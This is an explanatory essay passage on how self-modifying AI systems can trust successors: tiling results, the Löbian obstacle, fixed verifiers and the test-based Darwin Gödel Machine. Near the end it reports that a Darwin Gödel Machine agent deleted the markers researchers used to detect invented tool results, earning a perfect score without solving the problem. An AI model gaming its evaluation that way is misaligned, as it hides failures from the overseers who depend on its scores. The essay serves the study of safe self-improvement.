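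Having accurate beliefs about its own beliefs isn't enough to keep an agent from procrastinating. Demski and colleagues also point out that the system is not computationally feasible.

They suggest starting instead from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims with limited computing power. Traditionally, beliefs count as rational only if no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that is certain to make the believer lose money. A limited computer can't meet this standard, because a bookmaker who had proved a difficult theorem could always win. Logical induction requires only that the system be hard to exploit, given how complicated a betting strategy is and how much computation it needs.

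But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. This matters for the decision theory that Demski and colleagues want to use.

### When an expected-utility maximizer wants to stay the same

Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that maximizes expected utility has any reason to modify itself. In their terms, an agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other agent when given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observation.

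In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on how its program works. They prove that the agent then has no strict preference for modifying itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that leaves it out but otherwise behaves identically, and the two have the same utility.

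This leaves out the most important difficulty, which is that a realistic agent has to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. An agent that works out every future action in advance doesn't need to trust a later version's reasoning.

A second version of the theory chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for mixing them. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other choice will be red, red is worth 0.7 × $5 = $3.50 and green is worth 0.3 × $10 = $3. It presses red, although pressing green twice would pay more, so it would have a reason to modify itself.

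Demski and colleagues therefore assume that problems like this don't arise. They then prove that the agent has no strict preference for self-modification even if it doesn't know its future actions. But they also need some strong assumptions:

- A self-modification always succeeds, changes the agent's response to only one observation, and doesn't cause further self-modifications.
- The agent knows the rule by which it makes decisions.
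- The agent doesn't underestimate the value of its best future action, even though it doesn't yet know which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

They describe their results as mathematical sketches. The results show that an agent with certain beliefs and goals has no reason to change itself, assuming the whole agent follows the decision theory. Even an agent that meets all the assumptions may modify itself if it considers the change exactly as good as staying the same. A verifier faces a different question, because it has to evaluate a replacement proposed by a planner that may have other goals.

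### Allowing the agent to make mistakes

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption that the agent knows the value of future actions. If the agent underestimates the value of the best future action by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, no self-modification looks more than ε better than the best alternative. With ε = 0.02, for example, the agent might modify itself for an apparent gain of 0.02 that comes entirely from its own underestimate.

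The paper then considers an agent that learns from experience and no longer has to know the value of its best action from the start. Under further conditions on what it learns, its average error and its average preference for self-modification both approach zero.

However, a low average error gives weak protection against permanent changes. Suppose the error is 1 at steps 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and zero at all other steps. The average over the first 1,000 steps is only 0.004, but the agent could replace itself with something disastrous at any of those four steps, and it wouldn't get the chance to learn from that mistake. Demski and colleagues similarly argue that an agent can't learn how good a permanent self-modification is, because it never sees all the consequences in a finite time.

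The extension also keeps the limit on what a self-modification can change. It can guarantee the best result without assuming a convenient structure for the problem only if the agent keeps exploring, which means trying actions whose value is still uncertain. This is a problem if some of those actions can't be undone. The extension is therefore a better account of how a learning agent could come to trust itself than of how designers could safely let it rewrite its program.

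### Is the obstacle a mistake?

Some people argue that the Löbian obstacle comes from a misunderstanding of what trust requires. In their view, any agent that acts on a proof already assumes that the proof's conclusion is true of the world, even though this assumption isn't one of the agent's axioms. A chess program, for example, doesn't prove that it has the right rules before making a move. If an agent accepts its own proofs in this way, it should also accept another agent's proofs in the same theory.

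This is correct for finished proofs, which a verifier can check, but the obstacle concerns the proofs that a successor will find later.

Supporters of the argument reply that a definition of trust must be wrong if an agent can't trust itself. They say it should be enough for the agent to assume that the theory it shares with its successor is sound, whatever else the successor believes. But they have to explain how this assumption affects the agent's decisions. If it has no effect, the verifier still rejects the successor. If the agent adds it as an axiom, it reasons in a stronger theory. It can then approve successors that use the old theory but not ones that also use the new axiom, which brings back the tower.

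The argument doesn't provide a new design by itself, but it correctly suggests that the system never has to prove soundness. Designers can assume soundness themselves and build a fixed rule around that assumption.

### Keeping the verifier fixed

Under such a rule, the system may replace its planner but not its verifier. The original guarantee holds for any planner, so there is no need to prove that the new planner is trustworthy. The system only has to check that the verifier is unchanged and that the new planner can still act only through proposals.

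Fallenstein and Kumar describe a similar rule for their operating system. An update needs a proof that it behaves safely until the next replacement. A simple code comparison shows that the update leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. The designers then must establish only once that the proof checker works and that its theory can be trusted.

This rule can allow a new fallback policy as well as new planners, if the system can prove that the new fallback does at least as well as the old one from every state. Any plan that later beats the new fallback also beats the old one, so the original guarantee still holds. This proof compares two specific policies and doesn't need a reflection principle.

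Designers can allow some changes to the verifier. Fallenstein and Kumar mention Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its whole proof checker if someone proves that the new checker accepts only sentences the old one could prove. The new checker may be much faster, and if the old theory is sound, everything the new checker accepts is still true.

| Proposed change | What the system needs | Does the designers' original trust cover it? |
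|---|---|---|
| New planner | A check that it can act only through the same verifier | Yes |
| New fallback policy | A proof that it is at least as good from every state | Yes |
| Faster proof checker | A proof that it accepts nothing the old theory couldn't prove | Yes |
| Checker with a stronger theory | A reason to trust the extra theorems | No |

This is probably enough for most systems. The planner benefits most from becoming more capable, while the verifier is meant to be small and simple. The trusted gate Amin describes likewise stays fixed while the interpreter changes. On the rare occasions when the verifier needs a stronger theory, people can replace it themselves, which keeps them involved in the changes that could remove every other protection.

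The case against it is that a system may need to change more than its designers expected. The Lean bugs show that even a small checker can need urgent repair. If the old checker accepts false theorems, a proof that its replacement accepts nothing more is of little use, and people have to step in. Fallenstein and Soares also expect that a self-improving system may eventually spread itself over many computers, with no single part corresponding to the original agent. Simply comparing code wouldn't then show whether the system still had the same verifier.

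The system may also create other machines. A warehouse robot that can't change its own verifier might still propose building a second robot without one. As with any other action, the verifier has to require a proof that building the second robot is at least as good as the fallback. If the second robot will choose its actions by finding proofs in the same theory, the current robot faces the Löbian obstacle again. Refusing to build such robots avoids the danger, but it also rules out the good ones.

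These drawbacks seem acceptable for a system whose owners can inspect and replace its verifier. The remedies based on new theories matter more for a system that must redesign itself, or build others like itself, without waiting for people.

### Using tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) drops the original Gödel machine's requirement for a proof. It is a programming agent that edits its own code. The agent can change its tools and its approach to problems, while the language model that powers it stays the same. The system runs each new version through a set of programming tests and keeps an archive of working versions from which it can develop more. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

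A proof-based system would probably have made none of these changes, because nobody knows how to prove that a new way of prompting a language model will solve more software problems. But a higher test score shows only that the new version did better on the tests, not that it is at least as good in every situation.

The researchers saw this problem when they tried to stop their agents from inventing the results of tools the agents hadn't used. One agent removed the markers that the researchers used to detect this behaviour, so it got a perfect score without solving the problem.

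Even with honest agents and realistic tests, the risk adds up over many replacements. If a new version passes 300 independent trials without a failure, designers can be about 95% confident that it fails in no more than 1% of cases. To keep the total risk over 300 replacements to about 1%, each replacement would need a failure rate of no more than 1 in 30,000. Showing this with 95% confidence for just one replacement would take about 90,000 trials without a failure.

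Designers can still use tests to choose a planner if they keep the verifier fixed. A process like the Darwin Gödel Machine could search for planners that find better plans and prove them more often. If it chose one that had only learned to score well on the tests, the robot would benefit less, but every action would still have to pass the original verifier. But the new planner might be better at finding flaws in that verifier, so the designers would have to keep the tests and the search from rewarding planners for finding them.
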